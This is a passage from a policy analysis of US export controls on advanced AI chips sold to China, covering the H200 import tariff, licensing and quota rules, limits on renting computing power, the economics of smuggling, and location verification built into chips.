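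The leading Democrats on Congress's two tax-writing committees call the result "an unconstitutional export tax system", Taylor reports. The argument for this view is that the government requires the chips to enter the country, taxes almost none of those that stay, and refuses the usual refund on those that leave. The importer therefore pays because the chip is going to China, as it would under an export tax.

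The administration can answer that the duty arises on entry, before any export, and applies to every chip without an exemption, even one that never leaves the country. It could also argue that a chip made in Taiwan and briefly tested in California is not "exported from" a state in the constitutional sense. A court would have to decide whether to judge the charge by its form or by its effect.

The Supreme Court's decision in *Federal Energy Administration v. Algonquin SNG* (1976) helps the administration, because it allowed a president to use Section 232 to charge licence fees on imported oil. But those fees were meant to reduce dependence on foreign oil. White & Case reports that the chip investigation likewise found the United States too dependent on foreign semiconductors, and a tariff on chips that soon leave the country does little to reduce that dependence. The administration says it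 made the exemptions because they help to build up the American technology supply chain.

The timing is also awkward for the government. Trump announced the 25 percent charge on 8 December 2025, two weeks before the Commerce Department sent him its findings. White & Case notes that the department hadn't published the report, so outsiders couldn't check whether it recommended this tariff or any particular rate.

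The tariff remained in operation well into 2026. TariffLens, a commercial tariff database, still listed one of the tariff's exemptions in August, and Taylor cites duties that Customs had assessed up to early November. JETRO (2026), Japan's trade promotion agency, describes how hundreds of importers sued for refunds of other Trump tariffs, which were imposed under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act. After a Supreme Court decision, the Court of International Trade ordered Customs in March 2026 to refund them. The order does not cover the chip tariff, which was imposed under a separate law, Section 232, but it shows that a government may have to return money it has already counted as revenue.

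The importers who pay the chip tariff have the clearest grounds to sue, but they depend on the same government for their licences, which gives them a strong reason not to. Huang said Nvidia would comply with a charge that went through proper procedures and applied to the whole industry. So the tariff could stay in place for years without being tested in court, even if its legal basis is weak.

### What the fee has raised

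Potential revenue depends on the price of an H200, which neither Nvidia nor the government has published for these sales. The university purchase described earlier, at about $62,000 a card, is a poor guide because that price included Chinese taxes and a reseller's margin. The table assumes prices of $30,000 and $40,000, as in the earlier estimate of deliveries, and applies the 25 percent fee to the full price.

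| Basis | Value of chips | Duty at 25% |
|---|---|---|
| 580,000 approved H200s at $30,000 | $17.4 billion | $4.35 billion |
| 580,000 approved H200s at $40,000 | $23.2 billion | $5.8 billion |
| Nvidia's licensed sales to China, quarter to 25 October 2026 | $2.4 billion | $600 million |
| Duty assessed up to early November 2026 | $3.8 billion | $955 million |

In the last row, the value of the chips is calculated from the known duty. BIS also approved about 300,000 AMD chips. Each $10,000 in price per chip would add $750 million to the potential total.

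Huang gave the committees a much larger figure for the market, about $100 billion a year, which implies $25 billion in annual fees. But he was describing the business Nvidia had "left behind" in China, which is much larger than the H200 sales that Washington has licensed and Beijing has allowed in.

The $955 million figure is the only public evidence of actual receipts. Taylor, a former Homeland Security official and a prominent critic of Trump, found it in Customs' published trade statistics, and estimates that Nvidia's disclosed sales account for $600 million to $820 million of it. The figure covers duty assessed, which may differ from the amount collected. According to Taylor, no department has published how much came in, how officials valued the chips or where the money went.

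BigGo Finance's description of H200 sales to China as minimal was accurate for the quarter to July, when they made up less than 1 percent of Nvidia's data-centre revenue and the company wrote off $400 million of excess H200 stock. It was no longer accurate by October. Even so, $955 million is at most 22 percent of what the approved H200s could have raised, and less than half a percent of the $200 billion in tariff revenue that Customs announced, as reported by Fox News.

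The duty gives a rough check on how many chips have moved. At $7,500 in duty per chip, $955 million corresponds to about 127,000 chips, and at $10,000 to about 96,000. Both figures are higher than the 60,000 to 80,000 that Nvidia's October-quarter sales suggest. The difference could be AMD chips, chips sold in other months, and chips that had entered the United States but that Nvidia had not yet recorded as sold.

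But neither figure is close to the 600,000 H200s that were reportedly waiting in Hong Kong. If they had all come through the United States at $30,000 each, the duty would have been $4.5 billion. For the duty on all of them to be $955 million, importers would have had to declare an average value of about $6,400 a chip. Most likely, the reports overstated the stock. Otherwise, many of the chips avoided the taxed route or importers declared them at very low values, and either would be worth investigating.

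### How importers could avoid the duty

A percentage duty creates an incentive to lower the declared price. The crudest method is a false invoice. At a 25% duty, declaring a $30,000 chip at $20,000 saves $2,500, or $25 million on a shipment of 10,000 chips.

An importer might also declare a lower value without lying. Customs usually starts from the price in the sale that brings the goods into the country. To use invented numbers, if Nvidia sells an H200 to a Chinese company for $30,000 and ships it through the United States, the duty might be $7,500. If Nvidia first buys the finished chip from a manufacturer in Taiwan for $10,000 and imports it under that sale, the duty could be $2,500, because the declared price leaves out Nvidia's margin. Customs law adds some costs back to the price, but the possible gap is why it matters that the government hasn't published how it values the chips.

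Officials can check a shipment's declared value by comparing the licence application, the customs entry and Nvidia's accounts, which should all give similar figures. A flat fee per chip would remove the need to check values, but buyers would pay the same fee on weak chips as on powerful ones.

False claims to an exemption are more dangerous, because they can hide the export itself. White & Case notes that the instructions don't specify how importers should prove an exempt use, although Customs demands documents for some similar exemptions. CFC smugglers avoided the American tax by pretending that goods for domestic customers were being exported. A chip smuggler would do the reverse, claiming that imported H200s were for an American startup and then sending them to China without a licence.

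The startup exemption looks especially easy to abuse. Customs borrows its definition from securities law, where an "emerging growth company" can have annual revenue of more than $1 billion. A shell company with no revenue could probably claim to qualify, and some accused smugglers have used newly founded American companies to buy chips.

Putting chips in servers doesn't by itself avoid the tariff, since the duty also applies to any article that contains a covered chip and falls under one of three tariff codes. It can even increase the duty. Suppose eight H200s at $30,000 each go into a server worth $320,000. The duty would be $60,000 on the chips alone but $80,000 on the whole server. An honest seller therefore has a reason to send the chips through the United States on their own and assemble the server elsewhere.

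Bundling helps an importer who uses it to disguise the goods. Only products under the three codes need a declaration about the tariff, so an importer who enters a server under a different code may never be asked about it.

Nvidia could openly avoid the duty by changing the product. An H200 with its memory slowed to just under 4,500 gigabytes a second would fall outside both ranges and not be subject to the duty, although it would still need a licence. The government could respond by widening the range.

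Customs told Fox News that it uses data analysis to find undervaluation, misclassification and importers who claim more than one exemption. In one case, an importer of iron, steel and aluminium allegedly claimed two exemptions to avoid $100 million in duty. Customs handles far more shipments of metals than of licensed H200s, so it should be able to inspect every chip import closely.

Inspectors should give false exemption claims priority over undervalued invoices. When a quota limits the number of licences, an undervalued invoice mostly lets the seller or buyer keep more of the scarcity rent, without increasing the number of chips that reach China. But a false claim of domestic use can put extra, unlicensed chips in China.

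### Whether payment makes security negotiable

The most common objection to the fee is that the government should not trade national security controls for money, and it would apply even if Customs collected every dollar. Representative Raja Krishnamoorthi, then the senior Democrat on the House's China committee, said of the 15 percent arrangement, "Chip export controls aren't bargaining chips, and they're not casino chips either." Meeks said that Huang's testimony showed how far the administration had "put U.S. national security up for sale".

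Huang told the committees that Trump saw the sales as an "opportunity for the United States". He called access to China "a big gift" and said it helped American industry as well as Nvidia. This defends selling the chips and would hold equally well if the government charged nothing. Critics who argue that H200s could help the Chinese military are likewise objecting to the sales rather than the fee. If they are right, the chips are just as dangerous without a fee, and the remedy would be a ban.

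The narrower objection is that the prospect of revenue led officials to approve sales they would otherwise have refused. The history of the H20 partly supports this, since the government lifted its block on sales when it expected a share of the revenue, although the chip had not changed. But some Chinese customers received licences even though Nvidia never paid the 15 percent, so payment can't have been a strict condition of approval.

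The H200 evidence is also mixed. BIS approved only about a quarter of the chips that companies asked to sell to China, and it still bars Blackwell sales even though Nvidia would pay the same 25 percent on them. An administration interested only in revenue would have approved more. But Huang says the rate began at 50 percent and ended at 25, which makes it hard to argue that the charge reflects the security risk of a sale. A fee based on risk would depend on the buyer and the likely use, not on what the seller thought it could afford.

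Critics also object to financial ties between Nvidia and Trump that are separate from the tariff. According to Taylor, Nvidia added $20 million to its donation for Trump's White House ballroom about five weeks before the chip approval, and Trump held between $13 million and $58 million of Nvidia stock at the end of 2025. Senator Richard Blumenthal said the sequence bore "every hallmark of a pay-to-play scheme". Nvidia calls the gift charitable, and Huang testified that it was unrelated to the chips. The timing alone doesn't prove either side right, but it weakens public confidence in a rate that the president set personally. This is a practical argument for leaving the decision to an agency that has to publish its reasons.

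Trump has since raised the possibility of the government buying a stake in Nvidia. Cameron reports that Trump told the *New York Post*, "I thought about it. I said, 'You know, maybe I should do it.'" The government collects no tariff when Nvidia sells chips to a Malaysian company that secretly passes them on to China, but it would profit from that sale as a shareholder.

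## Deciding who may buy and closing routes around the licence

The fee and the quota determine how many chips a government sells and at what price, but not who receives them. The same chip can be used to recommend videos or to help design a weapon, so a licensing regime also needs rules on which chips it covers, which buyers qualify, how many chips each may have, which countries need licences, and whether renting computing power counts as buying it. Some buyers will respond to these rules by turning to whatever falls just outside them.

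### Which chips

Under its January 2026 rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) reviews an application to export a chip to China or Macau case by case if the chip's total processing performance is below 21,000 and its memory bandwidth is below 6,500 gigabytes a second. An H200, at about 15,800 and 4,800, is below both limits. A Blackwell B200 exceeds the performance limit, at about 36,000, so an application to export one will probably still be refused.

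A chipmaker can get around a ceiling by designing a chip that fits just beneath it, as Nvidia did with the H800 and the H20. The January rule makes this hard to do for China alone, because a seller can ship China no more than half of what it has shipped of the same product to American customers. A chip that has not been shipped to American customers therefore cannot be shipped to China.

Chinese companies can still buy weaker processors that need no licence. Downing (2026) reported in *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China* that these cards were running short in early November. This suggests that Chinese buyers were already relying on them, though Nvidia may simply have made too few. Buyers who want chips better than the H200 have to rent or smuggle them.

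### Which buyers

The January rule puts most of the work of checking a buyer on the exporter, who has to give BIS several things:

- confirmation that the chips are not for military or intelligence users, or for work on nuclear, missile, chemical or biological weapons, and that no military user or company on the Entity List will have remote access to them
- an account of how the buyer checks its own customers
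- a description of the physical security at the site
- a list of any remote users based in, or controlled from, China and seven other places, including Russia and Iran
- for a buyer that rents out computing power, assurance that it won't pass on models trained on the chips to anyone the licence doesn't name, unless BIS agrees

The independent laboratory that tests each shipment chooses its own sample and must have an American headquarters and no financial stake in the deal. Its tests can detect a B200 passed off as an H200, but they provide no information about the buyer.

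BIS gets most of its information about the buyer from the buyer itself, through a seller that wants the sale. The agency has said it will "routinely confirm the accuracy" of what exporters certify. It expected the new policy to bring in only about 100 more applications a year, few enough for officials to examine each one closely. But an exporter can apply with just a promise to certify everything before the chips ship, so an approval doesn't prove that BIS had already seen the evidence.

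The licence records released by the House committee show how a company can pass one department's screening and fail another's. BIS approved 75,000 Nvidia chips for Tencent, which the Pentagon had added to its list of Chinese military companies in January 2025. Tencent called its listing a mistake. Alibaba, Baidu and BYD also won approvals, and Bloomberg reported in November 2025 that the Pentagon had concluded they belonged on the list too.

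BIS broke no rule by approving Tencent. The Pentagon's list mainly restricts the Pentagon's own purchasing, and the January rule doesn't refer to it, relying instead on the Entity List and the narrower definition of a "military end user" in the export regulations. Most of Tencent's business is games, messaging and payments, so BIS may have been right to think the chips would serve civilian customers. Still, when two departments reach opposite conclusions about one buyer, the licensing agency should at least have to explain why it disagrees.

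Nvidia's Jensen Huang responded to such worries in July 2025, telling CNN that the Chinese military won't depend on American chips because Washington could cut off the supply at any time. This argument is more convincing for equipment that needs spare parts for decades than for AI, since a developer can keep a model after losing access to the chips used to train it.

Subsidiaries of listed companies are another gap. In September 2025, BIS extended the Entity List's restrictions to companies at least half owned by listed ones. *One Year Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls* (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2025) then suspended the change for a year from November. BIS approved every licence in the released records during that year, when a listed company's subsidiary faced no automatic restriction. The exporter or BIS had to notice the connection and decide that it mattered.

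Front companies are even harder to catch because they appear on no list. Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company that investigators suspect of passing chips to China, bought openly from Nvidia. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the Commerce Department had been late to restrict sales to Megaspeed. In a joint statement reported in ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026), Commerce and the Justice Department responded that Commerce had opened an investigation in 2024 and asked Nvidia for its sales records in May 2025. Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed the next month.

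By Commerce's own account, then, Megaspeed could keep buying for at least several months while under investigation. Officials may have had reasons to wait, since stopping sales would have alerted the suspects. President Trump suggested another reason, that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick might have held back to avoid a "blow up" in relations with China. A government could limit the damage by capping a suspect's purchases at their past level while it investigates, which would be less likely to alert the suspect than a ban.

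### How many chips each

The January rule caps shipments to China as a whole at half of American shipments. BIS measures the cap in computing power, but this gives the same result as counting chips because the rule compares shipments of the same product.

The limit is looser than it sounds. It covers all sales since the product's launch, so to ship the nearly 580,000 H200s that BIS approved by May, Nvidia needed to have sold at least 1.16 million in the United States over about two years. The count never resets, so a seller could keep exporting an old chip after Americans had stopped buying it. Each product also has its own limit. If AMD launched another qualifying chip that sold well in the United States, China's total allowance would grow without any decision by BIS to raise it.

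The rule sets no maximum for individual buyers, although the released records suggest that BIS used a limit of 75,000 chips. The limit seems to have applied separately to each supplier's sales to each customer. ByteDance and Tencent each won approval to buy 75,000 chips from Nvidia and, through a subsidiary, another 75,000 from AMD, so each group could have bought 150,000. To stop one buyer from building up too much computing power, a limit would have to cover a corporate group's total purchases from all suppliers.

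### Which countries

When only exports to China need a licence, smugglers go through the nearest country where none is needed. In November 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) extended the requirement to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, which the bureau described as having "a higher-than-normal risk of diversion". According to Morrison Foerster, the rule also restored earlier requirements for many other countries, including much of the Middle East.

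Chinese companies can't avoid the licence requirement by buying through a subsidiary abroad. Since November 2023, exporters have needed a licence to sell advanced chips to any company whose parent has its headquarters in China, wherever that company is. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) reminded exporters of this in guidance dated 31 May.

The two governments' rules favour different locations. Washington reviews H200 exports case by case only for users in China or Macau, and presumes it will refuse if a Chinese company wants the same chips in Malaysia. Beijing reportedly wanted most of each company's H200s to stay outside the mainland. Hong Kong satisfies both because it is outside the mainland but American export rules treat it as part of China. This may be one reason so many H200s were reportedly waiting there in November.

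Companies with an American headquarters or parent need no licence for the five new countries. Without this exemption, Microsoft or Amazon would have to apply for a licence each time it expanded a data centre in Singapore. In return, exporters must file monthly reports (Stan, 2026, *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*).

The exemption gives smugglers a reason to buy through American companies. The owner of Earthmade and several others accused of smuggling allegedly did so even before the exemption existed. The risk depends largely on how strictly BIS decides which companies count as American. A company with a rented office in California and no other operations there would pose a much greater risk than a large cloud company. The monthly reports should help if someone reads them, since a new company placing large orders for Malaysia would stand out.

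Smugglers can also move to countries where exports still need no licence, much as CFC smugglers moved from Miami to the Mexican border. BIS gave the commerce secretary power to add countries, so the licence requirement can be extended to the new routes. Even if this always happens after the smugglers have moved, each move forces them to find new middlemen and warehouses, which adds to their costs.

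### Quotas for whole countries

The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule would have limited how much computing power most third countries could import. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) exempted 18 close allies, including Japan and Taiwan, from this limit and barred nearly all exports to arms-embargoed countries such as China. It set quotas for every other country through 2027. The November 2026 rule formally repealed this system.

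The table converts the main limits into chips, using about 15,800 units of total processing performance for each H100 or H200.

| Limit | Total processing performance | H100s or H200s |
|---|---|---|
| Diffusion Rule: quota for one country through 2027 | 790 million | about 50,000 |
| Diffusion Rule: one buyer's yearly purchases without a licence | 26.9 million | about 1,700 |
| November 2026 rule: rented computing power that triggers a licence | 12 million | about 760 |

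Large data-centre operators could get approval to build outside the quotas. The trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg described two kinds of approval in *Tougher export controls new license exceptions aim to protect AI*. American and some allied companies could apply for "universal" approval, which let them build in most of the world. Companies from other countries, except those under arms embargo, could apply for "national" approval, which covered specified locations. In answer to exporters' questions, the Bureau of Industry and Security said that chips for a company with national approval would count against that company's own allowance instead of the country's.

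A quota limits the damage when screening fails. Megaspeed imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors, more than twice the Diffusion Rule's quota for a whole country. To buy that many under that rule, it would have needed a national approval, which came with closer inspection. The November rule sets no total for Malaysia, so if BIS approves a convincing front company there, the rule doesn't limit how much the company can buy.

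Quotas have serious drawbacks, though. Lawful data-centre operators in Malaysia wanted far more than 50,000 chips, and a tight limit would have created a shortage there like the one in China, with a price premium that gave local buyers a reason to smuggle. The exemption for small purchases was another weakness. Thirty shell companies could each have bought 1,700 chips without applying for a licence, and together they would have imported as many chips as a whole country's quota allowed.

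BIS also announced the Diffusion Rule four months before companies had to comply, and buyers used the time to stock up. The November rule took effect three days after BIS released it, which left buyers no time to order more. Suppliers had 30 days to complete some shipments already on their way.

### When renting counts as buying

Until November 2026, a Chinese company that couldn't buy a B300 could rent one remotely. BIS had decided in 2009 that providing computing power over a network is not an export, and it confirmed this in 2014, as the law firm Wiley recounts in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*.

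The new rule restricts large rentals of computing power by controlling chip shipments. A supplier needs a licence to ship advanced chips if it knows they are for a data centre that will provide more than 12 million units of total processing performance to companies with headquarters or parents in China, Macau or an arms-embargoed country. That is equivalent to about 760 H100s or H200s (95 eight-chip servers) or 330 of the faster B200s. BIS will review applications case by case, so large rentals are not banned.

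The threshold is low compared with the largest AI data centres, but a Chinese developer can still train a model the size of DeepSeek's V3 abroad without a licence. DeepSeek reported that it trained V3, the base model for R1, on 2,048 H800s, which match the H100 in processing performance. The training took 2.8 million chip-hours, or about two months. With 760 chips, it would have taken about five months. By late 2026, however, the leading models needed far more computing power.

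Two provisions make it harder to split a large rental into small ones. Morrison Foerster notes that BIS adds together "linked data centers", which are sites that share work over a network as if they were one. An operator also needs a licence if it buys chips for other customers and later rents more than the threshold to Chinese ones. But ten separate data centres could each rent 700 chips to the same Chinese company. This would be awkward for training one large model, because the chips have to exchange data constantly, but it would work well for running finished models, because each site can answer users on its own.

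BIS exempted commercial recommender systems, which choose the videos and products that online companies show to users. ByteDance and Alibaba depend on these systems, which pose little military risk. However, the same chips can run a recommender system and train a language model on the same day. To comply with the exemption, an operator would have to monitor what its tenants run, which many cloud companies promise not to do.

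Data centres that already served Chinese customers have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence to continue. Those that continue without one "face future export restrictions". BIS probably chose this threat because its earlier opinions make it hard to punish anyone for renting out chips that arrived lawfully. The threat should work on an operator that plans to keep buying Nvidia's newest products, but it gives an operator that already has all the chips it needs much less reason to turn Chinese customers away.

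Renting from a data centre in the United States may remain possible too. The requirement applies when someone exports a chip or moves it within or between foreign countries, so it does not cover a chip installed in Texas. American authorities could at least inspect such a data centre easily and cut off its tenants at short notice.

Companies have gone further than the rule requires. Before BIS acted, according to Downing, Nvidia was already telling cloud partners that at least 51 percent of their business had to come from non-Chinese customers. Ten days after the rule's release, chip sellers were refusing to supply cloud companies that rented any capacity to Chinese firms, as Stan reported in *Nvidia sellers reportedly bar neoclouds from renting to Chinese firms* (2026). A supplier can't easily tell whether a customer is renting out 700 chips or 7,000, so it is safer to refuse. Chinese companies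 may therefore lose access even to the small rentals that BIS chose not to restrict.

### Whether closing rentals sends buyers back to smugglers

Renting chips was an attractive substitute for smuggling them because it was lawful, needed no false paperwork, and let a company stop paying when a better chip came out. ChinaTalk estimated that Chinese firms could use about 1 million H100-equivalents this way, more than Epoch's median estimate of 660,000 smuggled by the end of 2025. If those companies had been unable to rent, some would surely have paid smugglers. In the chip model, ending the rental of 100,000 chips increases the number smuggled by 50,000.

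Smuggling grew even while renting was legal. Epoch estimates that smuggled computing power tripled between 2024 and 2025. In *No Red Flags*, Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026) estimate that restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts of electricity ended up in China. At about 1.4 kilowatts for each H100, including its share of the server and cooling, that would be roughly 1 million H100s. Renting may still have slowed smuggling, because total demand was rising fast enough for both to grow.

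Smuggling and overseas rental also serve partly different customers. A military laboratory is unlikely to run secret work on a rented computer in Johor. A large internet company with business overseas may be equally unwilling to own smuggled chips, because it fears American sanctions. If most rented chips served companies like that, closing the rental market would send less than half of that demand to smugglers.

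Prices since the rule are consistent with some Chinese companies leaving the foreign rental market and buying at home instead, which would lower rents abroad and raise prices in China. B300 rental prices fell as Asian data centres looked for American tenants (Stan, 2026, *B300 rental prices fall as Asia’s data centres look for US buyers*). Inside China, the reported black-market price of B300 equipment rose from $2.8 million in early November to as much as $3.4 million by the end of the month. But three weeks of data can't establish that demand moved, especially since the Chinese figures may describe different equipment, the higher one is an asking price, and prices there had been climbing since the spring.

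The research firm SemiAnalysis has counted $12.58 billion of AI cloud business that customers delayed or cancelled after the rule, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026). If that is the value of four-year contracts at $3 per chip per hour, it represents about 120,000 chips. In the model, losing that many would lead to 60,000 more chips being smuggled. SemiAnalysis expects Chinese laboratories to respond by training models in China and running them overseas, an arrangement that the 760-chip threshold favours. Training in China would require more chips there, whether licensed, domestic or smuggled.

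In *US signals tighter chip curbs as China advances domestic alternatives*, an article in the state-run *Global Times*, Tao (2026) reported Chinese analysts' view that tighter controls could partly constrain access to computing power but speed up the switch to domestic chips. A state newspaper has reason to play down the harm, so the admission of a constraint is more informative than the prediction about domestic chips. Tao also cited a CNBC report that tighter access to Nvidia chips, together with efforts to stop Chinese developers from copying American models, could widen the gap between the two countries' best models through 2027. The gap would be unlikely to widen if smugglers could replace all the chips the rule blocked.

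Supporters of the rule care most about that total. Representative John Moolenaar, quoted in the Select Committee on the CCP's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026), welcomed it as a way to "help protect America's lead in the AI race". The rule succeeds by that standard in the model, because Chinese companies lose 100,000 rented chips and replace only half of them. It would fail if a government judged it by the amount of smuggling.

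Washington could offset the rise in smuggling by licensing more H200s. In the model, ending renting adds 50,000 smuggled chips, and licensing another 100,000 chips cuts smuggling by the same amount. Chinese companies would then have as much computing power as before, and at a fee of $5,000 per chip the government would collect $500 million from buyers who paid it nothing when they rented. But a licensed chip is not equivalent to a rented one, because the change would move 100,000 chips from foreign data centres, where the government has some power to cut off users, to China, where it has almost none.

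### What partner countries enforce themselves

American officials can refuse to license a shipment to Malaysia, but they depend on the Malaysian government to search a warehouse there. Partner governments' own laws cover only parts of the problem.

Malaysia comes closest to the American approach. In July 2025 its trade ministry began requiring a permit to export high-performance American AI chips or move them through the country. This gives Malaysian officers a basis in their own law for stopping a shipment to China. The rule does not cover Chinese companies that rent chips kept in Malaysia, and the government has little incentive to extend it to them, because data centres have brought a great deal of investment to Johor.

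Singapore's government has said it has no legal duty to enforce another country's unilateral controls, but that it will act against companies that use deception to get round them. In February 2025, prosecutors there charged three men with fraud for allegedly misleading server suppliers about who would use the equipment. Singapore has also confirmed that it investigated Megaspeed over "potential false declarations" about servers that went through Singapore to Malaysia, ABC News reports. An exporter who told the truth about selling to China might commit no offence in Singapore, but few would try because an honest declaration would alert the American supplier.

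Taiwan's export controls matter because many of the chips and servers come from there. In June 2025 it added Huawei and the chipmaker SMIC to a list of companies to which Taiwanese firms can't export strategic goods without a permit. Such a list works against well-known companies, but a new front company in Thailand can buy freely until someone adds it.

The November rule is meant to give these governments a stronger motive to stop evasion. BIS said it would watch for countries that tolerate evasion, and might restrict imports from them, require more licences or downgrade their standing under American export rules. For Malaysia, which sells large quantities of electronics to the United States, an import restriction could cost far more than losing a few data-centre tenants. The threat may also make officials slower to report the smuggling they find, since each seizure is evidence that chips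 were passing through their country.

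## Verifying where chips are and punishing diversion

A buyer who is thinking of passing a chip on has to weigh the profit against the risk of punishment. In the chip model, a smuggler buys a chip for $20,000 and, under a total ban, sells it for $42,000. Suppose officers who catch the smuggler before the sale confiscate the chip and impose a $100,000 penalty.

### When smuggling pays

The smuggler gains $22,000 by succeeding and loses $120,000 by failing. Ignoring the costs of transport and concealment, smuggling is worthwhile unless the chance of being caught exceeds

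(*p* − *c*) ÷ (*p* + *F*)

where *p* is the resale price, *c* the purchase price and *F* the penalty. Here that is 22 ÷ 142, or about 15 percent. Licensing more chips lowers the resale price, and with it the chance needed to deter smuggling.

| Chips licensed in the model | Resale price | Gain per smuggled chip | Chance of being caught needed to deter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $42,000 | $22,000 | 15% |
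| 550,000 | $31,000 | $11,000 | 8% |
| 900,000 | $24,000 | $4,000 | 3% |

Licensing more chips and enforcing harder can therefore substitute for each other. If the chance of capture is 8 percent, a government that licensed no chips would have to raise the penalty to $220,000 a chip to get the same deterrence as one that licensed 550,000. But licences increase the total number of chips in the restricted country, while enforcement reduces it.

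These prices assume that smugglers are still supplying the market. If enforcement stopped them all, chips would become scarcer and smuggling would become more profitable. With 550,000 licences, the price would rise from $31,000 to $38,000, and the chance needed to keep smugglers out would rise from 8 to 13 percent. Under a total ban, the most eager buyer would pay $60,000, and the chance needed would be 25 percent.

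### How likely smugglers are to be punished

Nobody has measured smugglers' real chance of being caught. They kept smuggling even though Epoch's estimate of total smuggling assumed that about 25 percent is discovered, which looks like more than enough to deter them at a price of $42,000. One reason is that Epoch's figure includes cases that only journalists have exposed, and exposure doesn't necessarily lead to punishment.

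Cases also surface late, as Earthmade's did. A smuggler caught after the sale has no chip left to confiscate, and if the courts don't recover the proceeds either, the chance of punishment needed to deter smuggling rises from 15 to 22 percent. If half of the cases that come to light end in a penalty, the chance of punishment is 12.5 percent, which is too low to deter anyone at $42,000. At $31,000 it would just be enough, because the chance needed is 11 percent even when the smuggler keeps the proceeds.

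A penalty of $100,000 a chip may also be optimistic. Under the Export Control Reform Act, the largest civil penalty for a big shipment is twice its value, or $40,000 on a $20,000 chip. With that penalty, the chance of being caught needed to deter diversion at a price of $42,000 is 27 percent. Criminal penalties go up to 20 years in prison, which should deter an American distributor much more than a fine, but a dealer who lives in China has little reason to fear an American court. There have been few convictions so far, and only one guilty plea in the Super Micro case.

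BIS has little capacity to raise these odds. Burga's *Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips*, a proposal from the think tank Institute for Progress, calls the agency "chronically underfunded and understaffed". The Chip Security Act, a bill that would require exporters to track where their chips are, would add only slightly to its staff. The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) estimates that the agency would need the equivalent of 10 more full-time employees to write the regulations, process licence applications, look for unlicensed exporters and report to Congress. Each would cost $240,000 a year, for a total of $12 million by 2031. The office also expects that "very few additional people and entities" would face penalties. It estimated the bill's effect on the budget, not on smugglers, but its figures give no reason to expect many more convictions.

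Inspections may not add much either if replica servers can fool inspectors, as prosecutors allege in the Super Micro case.

### Locating a chip by signal delay

A chip could help show where it is. Rajaraman and colleagues describe the simplest method. A landmark, which is a server at a known location, sends the chip a message. The chip returns a reply signed with a secret key, and the landmark times the round trip.

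The round-trip time of a signal limits how far away a chip can be, because no signal travels faster than light, which covers about 300 km in a millisecond. If the round trip takes 5 milliseconds, the chip is at most 750 km away. Light in optical fibre travels at about two-thirds of that speed, so over fibre the limit is 500 km, or 100 km for each millisecond of the round trip.

A timing check can prove that a chip is near a landmark, but not that it is far away. Suppose the landmark is in Singapore and the chip belongs in a data centre in Johor, just across the strait. A 5-millisecond reply shows that the chip isn't in mainland China, which is more than 2,000 km away. A 40-millisecond reply could come from a chip 4,000 km away or from one in Johor on a congested network.

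Replies to several landmarks narrow down a chip's location, but according to Burga only to within tens or hundreds of miles. That is enough to tell Malaysia from China, but not an approved data centre from a nearby warehouse, or Hong Kong from Shenzhen. Location also doesn't show who is using the chip. A server in Johor would pass every check while a Chinese company rented it, so location checks do nothing to enforce the November 2026 rule on remote access.

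Burga argues that a chip's failure to respond to a location check would be useful evidence too. It wouldn't prove that the chip is in China, but BIS could no longer confirm that it isn't, and could concentrate on such chips. This works only if missing responses are unusual. If 2 percent of 100,000 chips stop responding every month because of faults and maintenance, BIS will have to account for 2,000 chips that haven't been diverted. Clusters of missing responses are easier to spot. A gap as large as the one at Megaspeed's sites should have shown up in the first round of checks.

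Burga considers the method fully protective of privacy because the exchange carries no private data and reveals only a broad area. That is a fair description of the signal, but the records built from it are more sensitive. A list of every advanced chip abroad, with its location and owner, would give the United States a map of other countries' computing power.

Another objection is that any software able to answer outside messages gives attackers one more thing to exploit. Chinese regulators raised a version of this objection in July 2025, when they summoned Nvidia to explain alleged "backdoor" risks in the H20. Nvidia denied that its chips had backdoors. If location checks made Chinese companies more reluctant to buy licensed chips, the checks would also lower the fee those companies would pay.

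### What Nvidia can already do

Nvidia announced Fleet Intelligence in December 2025. The software lets customers monitor their chips' performance across data centres and could indicate which country a chip is in, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Rep. Foster Chip-Tracking Mandates Were Feasible, Report Says* (2026), which summarises an MIT Technology Review article. Nvidia has not said whether the software could prevent smuggling. As Rajaraman and colleagues point out, it is optional and controlled by whoever operates the chips. It provides little evidence about dishonest data centres, though it can help honest ones show that they have kept their chips.

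The industry has given conflicting answers about whether chip tracking is feasible. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking requirements in the Chip Security Act "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor of the bill, says that Nvidia's representatives said in technical discussions, "yeah, of course we can do this." He said they never put it in writing, and Nvidia didn't respond to requests for comment. The two positions may be closer than they sound, because getting millions of chips to answer a message reliably enough to justify an investigation is harder than getting one chip to answer.

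### Chips that need permission to run

Some engineers have proposed going further, so that a chip stops working unless someone renews its permission. The early designs relied on offline licensing, in which a chip carries an allowance of computation that runs down with use. The owner needs a new signed code to top it up, which a regulator can refuse to issue. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* describes a version with thousands of small security blocks spread across the chip. Ten thousand blocks of up to 40,000 transistors each would use about half a percent of the transistors in an H100.

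No working prototype exists. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites an estimate that development would take 18 months to four years, and that it would take another four years before enough chips had the feature. A programme that began now would therefore take effect between 2032 and 2034, by which time the H200s that BIS is licensing today will be obsolete.

*5G CATS*, the November 2026 proposal by Rajaraman and colleagues, ties a chip's permission to run to a location check. It would put a 5G radio, an encryption unit and a switch inside the chip's package. A licensed carrier would run a private 5G cell at each approved site, and the chip would answer timed messages through it. Each time the chip passed a check, it would receive a short "execution lease", a signed permission to keep computing. If it failed, it would stop when the lease ran out and start again after passing the next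 check.

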